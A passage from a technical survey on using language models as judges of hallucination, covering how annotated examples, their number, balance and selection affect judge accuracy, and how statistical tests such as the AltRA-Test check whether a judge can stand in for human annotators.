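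| Task | Zero-shot o3-mini-high | o3-mini-high | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 75.1% | 85.1% | 84.0% | 80.6% |
| Answers to questions | 81.6% | 85.4% | 84.2% | 81.2% |
| Summaries | 80.3% | 84.9% | 82.7% | 83.7% |

For o3-mini-high, the examples added 10.0 points on business descriptions, 3.8 on answers and 4.6 on summaries. The gains on answers and summaries are much smaller than on FaithBench, probably because RAGTruth has more easy cases that a zero-shot judge already gets right. This comparison has no zero-shot scores for Gemini or Llama 4, so it doesn't show how much the examples helped them.

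The test slightly disadvantages FaithJudge because Tamber and colleagues dropped every source for which none of the six responses contained a hallucination. Whenever all five examples are clean, the sixth response must therefore contain a hallucination, so a judge that took five clean examples as a sign of an easy source would be wrong every time. This can't happen when FaithJudge assesses a new model, because the prompt then includes all six annotated responses, at least one of which has a hallucination.

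### Adding more examples

Tamber and colleagues also varied the number of annotated summaries in the FaithBench prompt. With more summaries, sensitivity improved noticeably, while specificity fell slightly but stayed high. They interpret this as the judge flagging hallucinations more readily when its prompt includes more of the mistakes that models make with that source.

The last point on their curve uses ten examples, and the tenth is the summary being judged, with its own annotations. That point shows how well the judge does when the prompt already contains the answer, so it shouldn't count as a test result.

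This curve supports using several examples but doesn't explain why they help. Each extra example covers more of the errors that the source tends to cause, illustrates again what counts as a hallucination, and often adds another flagged summary to the prompt. All three could make the judge flag summaries more often.

### Why the examples might help

The most obvious explanation for the gain is that annotations show which parts of the source are easy to get wrong. For example, a judge given the annotation of GPT-4o's mix-up of the two works called "Hourglass" can check the next summary for the same mistake. If this is the main reason, the gain should be largest for errors that also occur in the examples, and examples from other sources should help much less.

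The annotations may also teach the judge the criterion. A zero-shot judge has to guess whether "nearly 3 hours" is an acceptable paraphrase of 2 hours 45 minutes, whereas annotated examples show how strict the annotators were. This could explain the large gain on business descriptions, since a judge is unlikely to know *RAGTruth*'s rule against reading an empty data field as a "no" without seeing it applied. But several models could also misread the same empty field in a source, so the gain fits both explanations.

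A third possibility is that the examples just make the judge flag more responses, and both judges did flag more. Compared with the best zero-shot prompt, annotated examples raised o3-mini-high's sensitivity from about 44% to 81% and its false-alarm rate from about 6% to 13%. They raised GPT-4o's sensitivity from roughly 37% to 94% and its false-alarm rate from 5% to 35%.

A simple model from signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much of the gain this explains. Suppose the judge gives every summary a suspicion score and flags those above a cut-off. Suppose also that the scores of faithful and hallucinated summaries follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centres are d standard deviations apart. Then:

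sensitivity = Φ(d + Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a larger d means that the judge separates the two groups better. The zero-shot rates for o3-mini-high give a d of about 1.4. If the judge kept that d and only lowered its cut-off until it wrongly flagged 13% of consistent summaries, it would catch about 61% of the Unwanted ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 74%. With examples, it caught 81%, which corresponds to a d of about 2.0. On these assumptions, about a third of the 15-point gain comes from flagging summaries more readily, and the rest comes from separating the two groups better. The bell curves are assumed for convenience, so this share is only a rough estimate.

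The examples seem to have only made Llama-3.1 8B flag more summaries. With its best zero-shot prompt, it caught about 29% of the Unwanted summaries and wrongly flagged 7% of the consistent ones. With nine examples, it caught at least 75% but also flagged more than half of the consistent summaries, so its balanced accuracy didn't change. A small model may be unable to use such a long prompt to better distinguish the two.

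Better separation could also come from the examples' labels alone, because passages vary widely in how many models they mislead. If eight of the nine examples contain Unwanted spans, the tenth summary probably does too, and a judge could guess this without comparing the summary with the passage. Researchers could easily measure this effect by predicting each summary's label from the majority label of the other nine. The closer this rule came to 84%, the less of the judge's performance could be attributed to its reading.

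The judge may also repeat the annotators' mistakes. If RAGTruth's annotators overlooked the same unsupported detail in several responses to a source, the examples would lead the judge to accept that detail, and the test would count this as correct. This is plausible because Yu and colleagues found many hallucinations that the original annotators had missed. Scoring FaithJudge's verdicts against refined labels would show whether it still has an advantage.

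### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Neither the 2025 preprint on FaithJudge nor the poster reports an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. Four versions of the prompt would answer most of the question. All of them contain the source and the new response, and they differ in the examples:

| Examples in the prompt | What the result would show |
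|---|---|
| Responses to the same source, without annotations | Whether other responses help on their own, for instance by making an odd claim stand out |
| Responses to the same source, each with one overall label but no marked spans | How much the judge gains from knowing how often models fail on this source |
| Annotated responses to a different source, printed with that source, with the same number of each label | How much comes from learning the criterion and from flagging more |
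| Annotated responses to the same source | The full method |

The most useful comparison is between the last two rows. In both, the judge sees human annotations with the same balance of labels, but only the full method shows it errors that models make with this source. If the scores were close, evaluators could annotate one good set of examples and use it for every source, which would take far less annotation work. A large gap would mean that each source needs its own annotations.

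Researchers should report sensitivity and specificity for each version, because a prompt that only makes the judge flag more can look like an improvement if the zero-shot judge was too lenient. Recording whether each hallucination in the test resembles one in the examples would also help. If the judge improves just as much on new kinds of error, traps can't fully explain the improvement.

### A similar result for privacy

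*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to AI assistants that send messages for their users. The judge decides whether a message leaks sensitive information and whether it omits something useful. In one test scenario, a user asked for an email requesting a grant for a health fair. GPT-5.5's email included the organisation's bank balance, which the funder did not need to know.

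The dataset has 1,350 invented scenarios, each with two messages by different models. The annotators, 599 people recruited through Prolific (an online platform for research participants), marked leaks and omissions in the messages and explained their choices. Four LLM judges then assessed new messages from 12 model runs on the 200 test scenarios, with and without the annotations for the same scenario. With the annotations, the average kappa between pairs of judges rose from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions, and all six pairs improved on both.

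This is weaker evidence than it appears, because judges that read the same annotations will tend to agree even when the annotations are wrong. A smaller test compared the judges' labels for 60 messages with labels the researchers had carefully made themselves. The table shows kappa averaged over the four judges, except in the last column, which shows kappa for the majority label of the Prolific annotators.

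| Type of error | No annotations | Annotations for the other message | Annotations for both messages | Annotators' majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Omissions | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The second column is the fair comparison with FaithJudge's leave-one-out test, since the judge is never given annotations for the message it is judging, though it has one annotated example where FaithJudge has nine. All four judges agreed better with the researchers on leaks, but on omissions two improved and two got very slightly worse. With only 60 messages, a single judge's kappa could easily be off by 0.2, so the small differences mean little. GPT-5.5's kappa for leaks rose from 0.59 to 0.67 with the other message's annotations, then fell back to 0.59 when it was also given annotations for the message itself. It may have followed some annotators' mistakes,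 or the change may be noise.

The experiment doesn't separate the explanations for FaithJudge's gain either, because the prompt without annotations also leaves out the other message. This matters most for omissions, which annotators mostly noticed because the other message included the missing information. A judge could make the same comparison without any annotations.

Another experiment in *PrivacyAlign* offers some evidence that annotations for the specific case matter. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own outputs, to train three small models to write better messages. One set of scores came from a judge that read the annotations for the same scenario. Another came from a reward model that had learned from annotations across the whole training set but did not see those for the scenario at hand. The table shows how many test messages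 neither leaked nor omitted anything.

| Model | Before training | Trained with the general reward model | Trained with the judge that read the scenario's annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The judge with the scenario's own annotations gave the best result each time, which suggests that a general standard is not enough. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the same scenario, because the general reward model learned only from preferences and leak labels, while the judge also had written explanations and omission labels. The models trained with the general reward omitted more, as one would expect from that difference.

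*PrivacyAlign* makes it more plausible that FaithJudge's gain extends beyond hallucination and beyond one judge. It isn't an independent replication, though, because Tamber and Jimmy Lin worked on both studies.

### The cost of the annotated pool

FaithJudge can only judge responses to sources that already have annotated responses. A company can't use it to check its chatbot's answers to customers in real time, because nobody has annotated other answers to the same questions. The company could instead choose a fixed set of typical questions, have people annotate several models' answers to each, and use FaithJudge to judge the answers of any new model it considers.

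Annotation takes a lot of work at first, but evaluating more models doesn't add to it. Vectara's benchmark uses 72 passages from FaithBench and 439 sources from RAGTruth, which together have 3,354 annotated responses. By July 2025, it had results for 46 models, covering about 23,500 new responses, without further annotation. However, each new source needs its own set of annotated responses. At FaithBench's standard, two or three people would need to annotate ten summaries per source.

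The annotated responses also come from older models. FaithBench's summaries come from models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral 7B, and RAGTruth's responses come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Current models probably make fewer of the same mistakes and some different ones. If the annotations help mainly by showing the judge where in the source models tend to make mistakes, they will help less as models change. They should stay more useful if the judge mainly learns from them what counts as a hallucination, since dropping "reportedly" is the same error whichever model makes it.

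The leave-one-out test can't detect this ageing, because the response under judgment always comes from the same generation as the examples. It often comes from the same model family too. FaithBench includes two sizes of Llama 3.1, and half of the models in RAGTruth are versions of Llama 2. Closely related models may repeat each other's errors, which would make the test easier than judging a new model from another company.

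Tamber and colleagues could check the family effect with their existing data by removing the responses of all other models in a model's family from the examples before judging its responses. To check the effect of age, they would need people to annotate a sample of current models' responses to the same sources without seeing FaithJudge's verdicts. They could then compare the judge's accuracy on these responses with its accuracy on the older ones.

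## Choosing which examples to show, how many and in what balance

An evaluator can't use FaithJudge to judge summaries of new documents, but may still have a pool of annotated responses to older ones. The three main ways to use this pool are to put the same few examples in every prompt, to search for the examples most similar to each new case, and to infer the annotators' standard from their annotations and write it into the instructions as rules.

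A council that summarises its public notices could show the judge a fixed set of examples, which might always include the annotated library summary, even when the new notice is about parking. It could instead use a retrieval system to find an older notice about parking. It could also give the judge a rule, such as "a changed date or price is always a hallucination", or combine these approaches.

Neither Luo and colleagues nor *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* found a reliable benefit from general examples in evaluating hallucination. Most of the detailed evidence on the number, balance and form of examples comes from other tasks and may not apply to hallucination.

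### A judge with six fixed examples

The most encouraging result on hallucination comes from *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about audio clips. Its questions contain traps, such as asking how many cat meows are audible in a clip of a doorbell. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reads the question, the response, a short rubric for that question and a written description of the clip, which it can't hear. It then labels the response grounded or hallucinated. It uses one prompt for claims about the clip and another for claims about the wider world, for which it can also search the web.

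Seven researchers labelled 1,000 responses, and the team used the labels to check the judge's rubric and prompt and to supply examples. Every prompt included the same six labelled responses, three grounded and three hallucinated. Wherever the judge disagreed with people, the team looked for a fault in the rubric or the prompt. In their illustration, a clip contains only a piano, and the question asks which violin technique the player is using. Under a rubric that requires an explicit correction, the response "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip" would fail. People would call that response grounded, so the rubric should also accept an admission of uncertainty.

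The finished judge agreed with the human labels on 90.1% of responses (kappa 0.797). People agreed with each other slightly more, by 4.2 percentage points and 0.08 in kappa. When the team added the components one at a time, the rubrics improved agreement the most. The examples then improved it further, web search changed little, and the revised prompt brought another clear gain.

These figures are probably too high for new data, because the team measured agreement on the same annotated responses that had guided the revisions and supplied the examples. They also kept the best-scoring of three rubric versions (the other two had kappas of 0.722 and 0.781) and the best-scoring of three prompt versions (the other two had kappas of 0.741 and 0.749). The annotators could see a rubric while labelling, so part of the rubrics' gain may come from the annotators and the judge following the same guidance.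 On 1,000 responses from each of two other audio benchmarks, the judge's hallucination rates were close to the human ones, which supports the judge's reliability, but less strongly than agreement on individual responses would.

### Turning annotations into rules

A safer way to revise instructions is to hold some labels back for testing. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the researchers labelled 540 responses for faithfulness without seeing which model wrote them or how an initial judge had scored them. They revised the judge's prompt until its verdicts followed their guidelines and labels more closely, then checked the final version on 108 other labelled responses. They tuned the prompt with DeepSeek V4 Pro but chose Kimi K3 as their main judge. Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with people but cost too much to run on everything.

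Rules are short, and anyone can read and dispute them. They can also cover cases that no example includes. But some standards, such as how loose a paraphrase can be before it changes the meaning, are hard to put into words, and examples may convey them better.

Software can also rewrite the prompt, but the results so far are less encouraging. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) ran 18 LLM judges on 20 annotation datasets to test whether each could replace a human annotator. For the open models, they tried GEPA, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt after reading about its failures. Judges passed the test in 18.8% of cases with the rewritten prompts, compared with 19.8% with an ordinary step-by-step prompt. These were small models on tasks ranging from irony to image labelling, so GEPA could still work for judging hallucination.

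A small set of labels can also be useful outside the prompt. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) describes statistical corrections, fitted to labelled cases, that convert a judge's raw scores into human ratings. These consistently beat the raw judge across the paper's datasets, while examples in the prompt did poorly by comparison. The tasks were not specifically about hallucination, but for a judge that returns a probability of hallucination, a similar correction is to move the cut-off to where it best matches the human labels.

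### Retrieving similar examples

Retrieval systems usually convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a new response, the system picks the stored examples whose embeddings are closest to its own. FaithJudge is an extreme case because it selects only examples with exactly the same source. Its success is weak evidence of how well looser matches work, since two notices about parking may share a subject but none of the details that models get wrong.

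*Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning* (2026) describes two safeguards that could also be used when choosing examples for a judge. The paper's system suggests questions that a RAG system can answer, using stored examples that record which earlier questions were answerable. Some of those records are wrong. When several stored examples are nearly identical, the method keeps one to represent the group and counts how many of the others share its label. It can then leave out that example if most of the others have a different label. In a pool of hallucination examples, this would catch some labels that one annotator got wrong and stop several versions of the same mistake from filling the prompt.

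Retrieval also makes the mix of labels unpredictable. If the six examples nearest to a new response are all faithful, the judge may be biased toward labelling the response faithful too. Retrieving the three nearest faithful examples and the three nearest hallucinated ones separately keeps the labels balanced. None of these studies compares retrieved examples with fixed ones for judging hallucination, so it is worth testing retrieval against a fixed set before relying on it.

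### The balance of accepted and rejected examples

The experiment by Ahmad and colleagues gives the most detail on how the mix of labels matters. It kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge's examples. The answers came from a video model that was given questions from two datasets: NExT-QA, where the reference answers are often phrases, and MSVD-QA, where they are mostly single words. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, accepted or rejected each answer based on the question and the reference answer, without access to the video.

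Each prompt had four examples with verdicts. Two annotators labelled the same 200 answers per dataset without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on about 85% of the answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled the rest. People accepted 56.5% of the answers on NExT-QA and 63.5% on MSVD-QA. The kappas in the table are calculated from the error counts.

| Dataset | Accepted examples out of four | Judge's acceptance rate | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Kappa with people |
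|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 0.36 |
| NExT-QA | 2 (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 0.17 |
| NExT-QA | 2 (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 0.30 |
| NExT-QA | 3 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 0.19 |
| MSVD-QA | 1 | 64.0% | 31 | 30 | 0.34 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 (first set) | 61.5% | 35 | 39 | 0.21 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 (second set) | 66.0% | 32 | 27 | 0.35 |
| MSVD-QA | 3 | 83.0% | 52 | 13 | 0.21 |

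When three of the four examples were accepted answers, the judge's acceptance rate on NExT-QA jumped to 86.0%, and it caught only 21 of the 87 answers that people had rejected, compared with 47 to 54 with the other sets. Using three rejected examples had almost no effect on the rate. If a hallucination judge behaved the same way, mostly faithful examples would make every model look better than it is, but mostly hallucinated ones would do little harm.

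Even with balanced examples, many individual verdicts were wrong. The judge's kappa with people never exceeded 0.36, while the two annotators' kappa with each other was about 0.69. On NExT-QA, one of the balanced sets gave a slightly lower kappa than the accept-heavy set. The judge's acceptance rate with that balanced set looked right only because 40 wrong acceptances and 42 wrong rejections nearly cancelled out.

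The main weakness is that the accept-heavy set contained the same four examples on both datasets, so both jumps come from a single set. That set also had a different mix of question types. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this can't explain such a large jump, because scores differ by only about 9 points between question types. This makes question type an unlikely cause, but something else about those four examples could have made the judge lenient, such as how loosely the accepted answers matched their references. Testing several accept-heavy sets would show whether the balance or the particular examples caused the jumps.

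The finding of no effect in the other direction also rests on a single reject-heavy set. A judge that already flags too much, as GPT-6 Sol did on RAGTruth, might well show the effect. The judge tested was a small, older model doing a different task, comparing short answers with references.

Textual entailment is closer to faithfulness judging, and an accepting example, one labelled as entailment, often helped in that task. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) gave five small models a single labelled example, drawn at random ten times for each label. Four of the models generally did best when the example showed entailment, though not all of the differences were statistically significant. The fifth, Mistral 7B, showed no significant effect.

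The example's label changed how often models chose each answer. With no example, Llama 3.1 would have had to change 14% of its predictions on MNLI, a dataset with three labels, for the proportions of its answers to match the true ones. This fell to 1% with an entailment example and rose to 30% with a neutral one. An example may push the model towards the example's label, which would help a model that uses that label too little and hurt one that already uses it too much. This explanation fits both studies, but neither tests it directly.

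A balanced set is therefore a sensible default for a judge whose tendencies are unknown. It has to be chosen deliberately, because most pools are unbalanced. If 10% of a large pool is hallucinated, about 95% of random draws of four examples will contain at least three faithful ones, the mix that worked badly for Ahmad and colleagues. Ahmad and colleagues also suggest calibration, which estimates the judge's built-in preference for one verdict and subtracts it, but they did not try it.

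### Variation between draws

The choice of examples matters even when their balance is right. When Ahmad and colleagues used one example instead of four, the acceptance rate on NExT-QA ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% across five random draws, a spread of 18 points. On MSVD-QA the spread was 14 points. Some of the spread came from the video model, which saw the same example and could change its answers. With four examples, excluding the accept-heavy set, the spread fell to about 4 points on NExT-QA and 2 on MSVD-QA.

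A result from a single draw can be misleading. One of the five examples raised the NExT-QA score by 16 points compared with no example, which would look like a major improvement if reported alone. The average gain over all five was 6 points, too small to distinguish from zero with so few draws. Ahmad and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over at least four draws, along with the result with no examples.

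The order of the examples is another source of variation. Ahmad and colleagues kept it fixed, and cite a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues in which changing only the order moved accuracy by up to 30 points on other tasks. That study used older models, but shuffling the order between draws takes no extra work and would reveal the problem if it still exists.

### How many examples

Omar and colleagues varied the number of randomly chosen examples from zero to 15 on five datasets. In most cases, results changed little after three to five examples, with two exceptions. Results on EPIC, a dataset about irony, were more sensitive to the number of examples. On SOMOS, a dataset of synthetic speech ratings, two Gemini models kept improving up to 15 examples. Only four pass-or-fail results changed after five examples.

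Three to five examples may not usually help. Across all 201 combinations of judge and dataset, judges passed 37.3% of the time with no examples and 35.3% with five. A majority vote among three prompts (one with no examples, one with examples and one with step-by-step reasoning) did best, at 41.3%, but needs three times as many calls.

The effect of examples varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. All five commercial judges did slightly worse with examples on SummEval, while all eleven judges improved on a dataset called Loneliness. Human annotators agreed very strongly on Loneliness, with an alpha of 0.90. When GPT-5.6 Terra replaced one of three annotators, agreement fell to 0.32 without examples and to 0.59 with them. The annotators evidently shared a standard that the instructions didn't fully convey, and the examples conveyed some of it.

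This suggests checking, before preparing examples, whether people agree with each other much more than the judge agrees with them. If they do, the judge has a standard to learn. If people barely agree with each other, more examples will mostly show the judge their disagreements. The pattern comes from only a few datasets, though, and Omar and colleagues did not choose them to test it.

In the entailment experiments by Dikaios and colleagues, the best number of examples ranged from one to 15, depending on the model and dataset. The number of examples barely changed the MNLI scores of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, so their "best" number means little. Phi-4-Mini's MNLI performance, however, collapsed with up to five examples, and with just one it gave every item the same label. With ten or more, it did about as well as Gemma 2, a model more than twice its size. When a small judge scores low,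 it is therefore worth checking its verdicts, because the cause could be a failure like this rather than poor reading.

Each of FaithJudge's examples gives the judge more information about the source it is checking against. Since general examples can't do this, there is less reason to expect a tenth general example to help.

### What to include with each example

An example can show only the verdict, or also the marked words and the annotator's reason. In at least one other task, examples without reasons can lower accuracy. In *MedUPS*, Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the next step in unusual medical cases. Five answer-only examples lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-397B from 53.2% to 47.0% and that of Qwen3.6-27B from 55.2% to 51.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly changed (60.9% to 60.4%). HuatuoGPT-3-8B gained two points, which the researchers attribute to seeing the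 output format.

Ben Shoham and colleagues suspect that the short examples led models that normally reason at length to answer too quickly. They did not test examples that included reasoning, so their result doesn't show whether such examples would have prevented the loss. Predicting a doctor's next step is also very different from checking a summary.

Soi and colleagues found that examples improved agreement on hallucination, even though the examples in their prompt for claims about the wider world contain only the verdict. They tell the judge in that prompt that the examples record only the part the annotator decided, and that it must still supply the rest of its answer. So verdict-only examples don't always hurt, and an instruction like this may help prevent hasty answers.

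Including the marked words and a short note still seems better for hallucination, since the examples would otherwise not show which claim was wrong. Running the same examples with and without their notes would be an easy way to measure how much the notes add.

### A worked choice for a pool of 60

In this invented example, a council has 60 annotated summaries, each of a different public notice. People found hallucinations in 24 and none in the other 36. The council wants to judge summaries of new notices.

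It first sets aside 40 summaries for testing, 16 hallucinated and 24 faithful, and keeps the other 20 for writing the prompt. Retrieval is not worth building for a pool this small, because few new notices would have a close match in it.

The council runs the judge without examples on those 20 and reads every disagreement. The judge passed "the road will reopen in May" where the notice says "is expected to", so the council adds a rule that dropping such a qualification counts as a hallucination. The judge also flagged "the council" as unsupported where the notice gives the council's full name, so the council adds a second rule allowing shortened names.

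Next, the council draws four sets of six examples from the 20. Each set has three hallucinated and three faithful summaries in shuffled order, with their sources, marked words and notes. The sets overlap because only eight hallucinated summaries are available. The council then runs all five versions of the prompt on the 40 test summaries, which takes 200 calls to the judge.

| Prompt (invented results) | Hallucinated summaries caught, out of 16 | Faithful summaries wrongly flagged, out of 24 | Balanced accuracy |
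|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 10 | 2 | 77% |
| Rules and set A | 13 | 3 | 84% |
| Rules and set B | 12 | 3 | 81% |
| Rules and set C | 13 | 4 | 82% |
| Rules and set D | 9 | 2 | 74% |

The four sets average about 80%, only three points above the rules alone, and set D did worse than using no examples. On average, the examples helped the judge catch fewer than two more hallucinated summaries. Set A's score is seven points above the rules alone, but that is weak grounds for adopting it and reporting 84%. With set A, the judge caught 13 of only 16 hallucinated summaries, which is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 57% to 93%.

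The council therefore keeps the rules-only prompt for now and annotates more summaries, looking especially for hallucinated ones. If three or four example sets still beat the rules-only prompt on the larger test, the council will add the most typical set rather than the highest-scoring one. It will then measure the final prompt on summaries it didn't use to make that choice.

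## Testing whether a judge can stand in for human annotators

The council's 40 test summaries were too few to choose between prompts. The council also can't use them to tell whether the judge could replace the people who labelled them, because that depends on how often those people agree with each other. To find out, the council needs several independent labels for each summary and a limit on how much worse than a person the judge can be.

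### Setting up the test

A judge has to be tested on responses that are new to it and to whoever wrote its prompt. This rules out responses that appear in the prompt as examples and responses that led someone to change the instructions after the judge got them wrong. Splitting the labelled data by source document is safer than splitting it by response. If five of ten summaries of the same notice are used to write the prompt, the instructions may fit that notice's quirks, which makes the other five an easy test. FaithJudge needs examples from the same source as the response it is judging, so its evaluators have to split the data by the model or model family that wrote the responses instead.

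The responses should come from the models and kinds of source that the judge will meet in use, because hallucination rates can vary widely with the mix. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, which used 900 answers, 72.3% of the answers to HotpotQA questions were hallucinated, compared with about 30% for TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They present the set as a way to compare judges, not as an estimate of how common hallucinations are.

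When hallucinations are rare, a random sample contains too few of them to measure the judge's sensitivity. If 5% of responses are hallucinated, a sample of 200 will have only about ten. Evaluators can add responses flagged by another detector, as long as they keep the random sample and report the two separately. If they choose these additions using the judge's own flags, they will learn little about the hallucinations it misses, which was a weakness of the video-search audit.

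At least three people should label each response independently, using the same written criterion as the judge and without seeing its verdicts. Zhang and colleagues hid both the models' verdicts and the benchmark's own labels from their annotator. Annotators should record their labels before any discussion. Most FaithBench summaries have three annotators, but the final labels are unsuitable because they were decided after discussion.

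The accuracy a judge needs depends on what it is used for. On AggreFact-Other, Llama-3.1-8B disagreed with the annotator on 28.6% of sentences. That was below the 32.2% limit Zhang and colleagues calculated for their comparison of the strict and mean rules, but such a judge would be too inaccurate for deciding whether to publish a particular summary.

### Comparing the judge with one annotator at a time

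No human annotator would agree perfectly with the others, so it is unfair to expect a judge to. Many studies instead report how often the judge matches the majority label, but this measure favours the annotators whose labels formed the majority.

Suppose three annotators label every summary as faithful or hallucinated, and any two of them agree on 80%. The three then split on 30% of the summaries, and each annotator is outvoted on a third of those, so each matches the majority 90% of the time. A fourth person who was equally accurate, and whose errors were independent of theirs, would match that majority only about 86% of the time, because the fourth person's label doesn't count toward it. A judge that scored 86% would therefore look four points worse than the annotators even if it was just as accurate.

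*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) avoids this by leaving out each annotator in turn:

1. At least three people label the same responses.
2. The researcher leaves out one person. For each response, the researcher works out what share of the remaining people chose the same label as that person, and what share chose the same label as the judge.
3. A paired t-test checks whether the judge matches the remaining people at least as well as the left-out person does, within a margin. The margin is 0.10 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.20 for experts.
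4. The researcher repeats this for every annotator and corrects for having run several tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

This method works well for a small team that labels everything. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) used it with three graduate students on two sets of questions, one of 74 and one of 72. The students could discard any item they felt unable to evaluate. That is reasonable, but a judge in use can't skip difficult items, so the number of discarded items is worth reporting.

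The test doesn't work when many people each label only a few items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 annotators rate ten pairs each, which was far too little data to test each person separately. It therefore dropped the pass rule and reported only how often the judge matched the other annotators at least as well as the left-out person did.

### The AltRA-Test, step by step

The AltRA-Test, which Omar and colleagues published in November 2026, solves this problem because it doesn't depend on who gave each label. It needs at least three human labels per response, but different people can label different responses. The three researchers who wrote the original test also worked on this one.

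1. From the N labelled responses, draw N at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each one, draw k of its human labels, usually three.
3. Make a copy of this panel and replace one randomly chosen human label for each response with the judge's label.
4. Calculate the agreement among the human labels, R_h, and the agreement in the mixed panel, R_m. Omar and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha.
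5. Calculate R_m − R_h + ε, where ε is the loss of agreement that the researcher will accept.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 a few hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repeats.

The margin grows with the disagreement among people:

ε = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_h)

Here c is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that the researcher will accept (0.1 by default), and k_c is the panel size for which that value was chosen (three). The fraction k_c / k shrinks the margin for larger panels, because replacing one label out of ten changes agreement less than replacing one out of three.

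If human agreement is 0.60 and each panel has three labels, the margin is 0.1 × (3/3) × 0.40 = 0.04, so the mixed panel's agreement may fall as low as 0.56. With five labels per panel, the margin would be 0.1 × (3/5) × 0.40 = 0.024. If human agreement is 0.90, the margin for a panel of three is 0.01.

If the judge uses each label as often as people do, Omar and colleagues' formulas imply that the default margin lets it disagree with a typical annotator up to 15% more often than two annotators disagree with each other. For example, if two people disagree on 10 summaries in 100, the judge may disagree with either of them on up to 11.5. This limit is the same for every panel size.

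A judge can fail the test even when its average loss in agreement is within the margin, if the result is too uncertain. On SummEval, human agreement was 0.60 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's mixed panel averaged 0.58, which is above the limit of 0.56. The panel still failed because the loss exceeded the margin in more than 5% of the repeats.

### How many judges pass

Omar and colleagues tested 18 judges on 20 datasets. With the default step-by-step prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations (35%). With each judge's best prompt, they passed in 95 (47%). In 49 of the 71 default passes, agreement rose when the judge's label replaced a human one, so the judge may have been a better choice than another annotator from the same group.

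Whether a judge passed depended heavily on the task, so a pass on one task is poor evidence that the judge would pass on another. Every judge passed on CEBaB, which has star ratings for restaurant reviews, but none passed with the default prompt on four other datasets, including one on persuasiveness and one on hate speech.

The figure of 95 overestimates how often judges would pass on new data. The proof that an unacceptable judge rarely passes assumes that the researcher fixed the prompt without looking at the test items, but this figure uses whichever of four or five prompts did best on those items. A borderline judge with an independent 5% chance of passing on each of five prompts would pass at least once 23% of the time. The real inflation is smaller, because all the prompts are tested on the same items and human labels, and some judges really do work better with a different prompt.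 The pass rates for the four prompting methods used on every judge, 35% to 41%, are a safer guide.

About 100 items were often enough. Judges that passed with 300 items needed a median of 111. This figure is slightly optimistic because it counts the smallest sample at which each judge passed, and a borderline judge can pass at one size by luck. Simulations suggest that yes-or-no tasks need more items. With four possible labels, a judge that was truly more accurate than people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. With two labels, such a judge passed 82% of the time with 200 items and less often with 100. For a judge that only answers "faithful" or "hallucinated", 200 items is a more sensible minimum.

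There is some evidence that the test picks out accurate judges. One of the datasets, CIFAR-10H, consists of photographs whose correct labels are known, and people labeled them correctly 94% of the time. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on it. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

None of the 20 datasets is about hallucination. The closest are probably ChaosNLI, which is about textual entailment, and SummEval, which contains ratings of summary quality. On SummEval, only two of the eleven judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, passed the AltRA-Test, even with each judge's best prompt. Six passed the original alternative annotator test, including the small Qwen3-8B, but GPT-5.6 Terra did not. Across all the datasets where Omar and colleagues could run both tests, the two gave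 the same result in 68 of 94 cases. The results may differ partly because only the AltRA-Test corrects for chance agreement, so a judge that mostly gives the most common score may do better on the original. Since the choice of test can determine whether a judge passes, researchers should choose the test before they see the results.

The AltRA-Test can also pass a useless judge when people barely agree, because the margin is then wide. In simulations, a judge that answered at random passed between 62% and 92% of the time when human agreement was below 0.05, though never when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. The test also can't detect errors that the judge shares with people, such as missing the same invented details that RAGTruth's annotators missed.

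Passing the test also doesn't show whether the judge's errors are mostly misses or false alarms. Evaluators still need to know its sensitivity and specificity, especially if they plan to correct a hallucination rate for the judge's errors.

### Easy and hard versions of the task

Many papers report high agreement between their judge and the people who checked it. These checks are useful, but they often test the judge on a task much easier than finding a subtle error in a summary.

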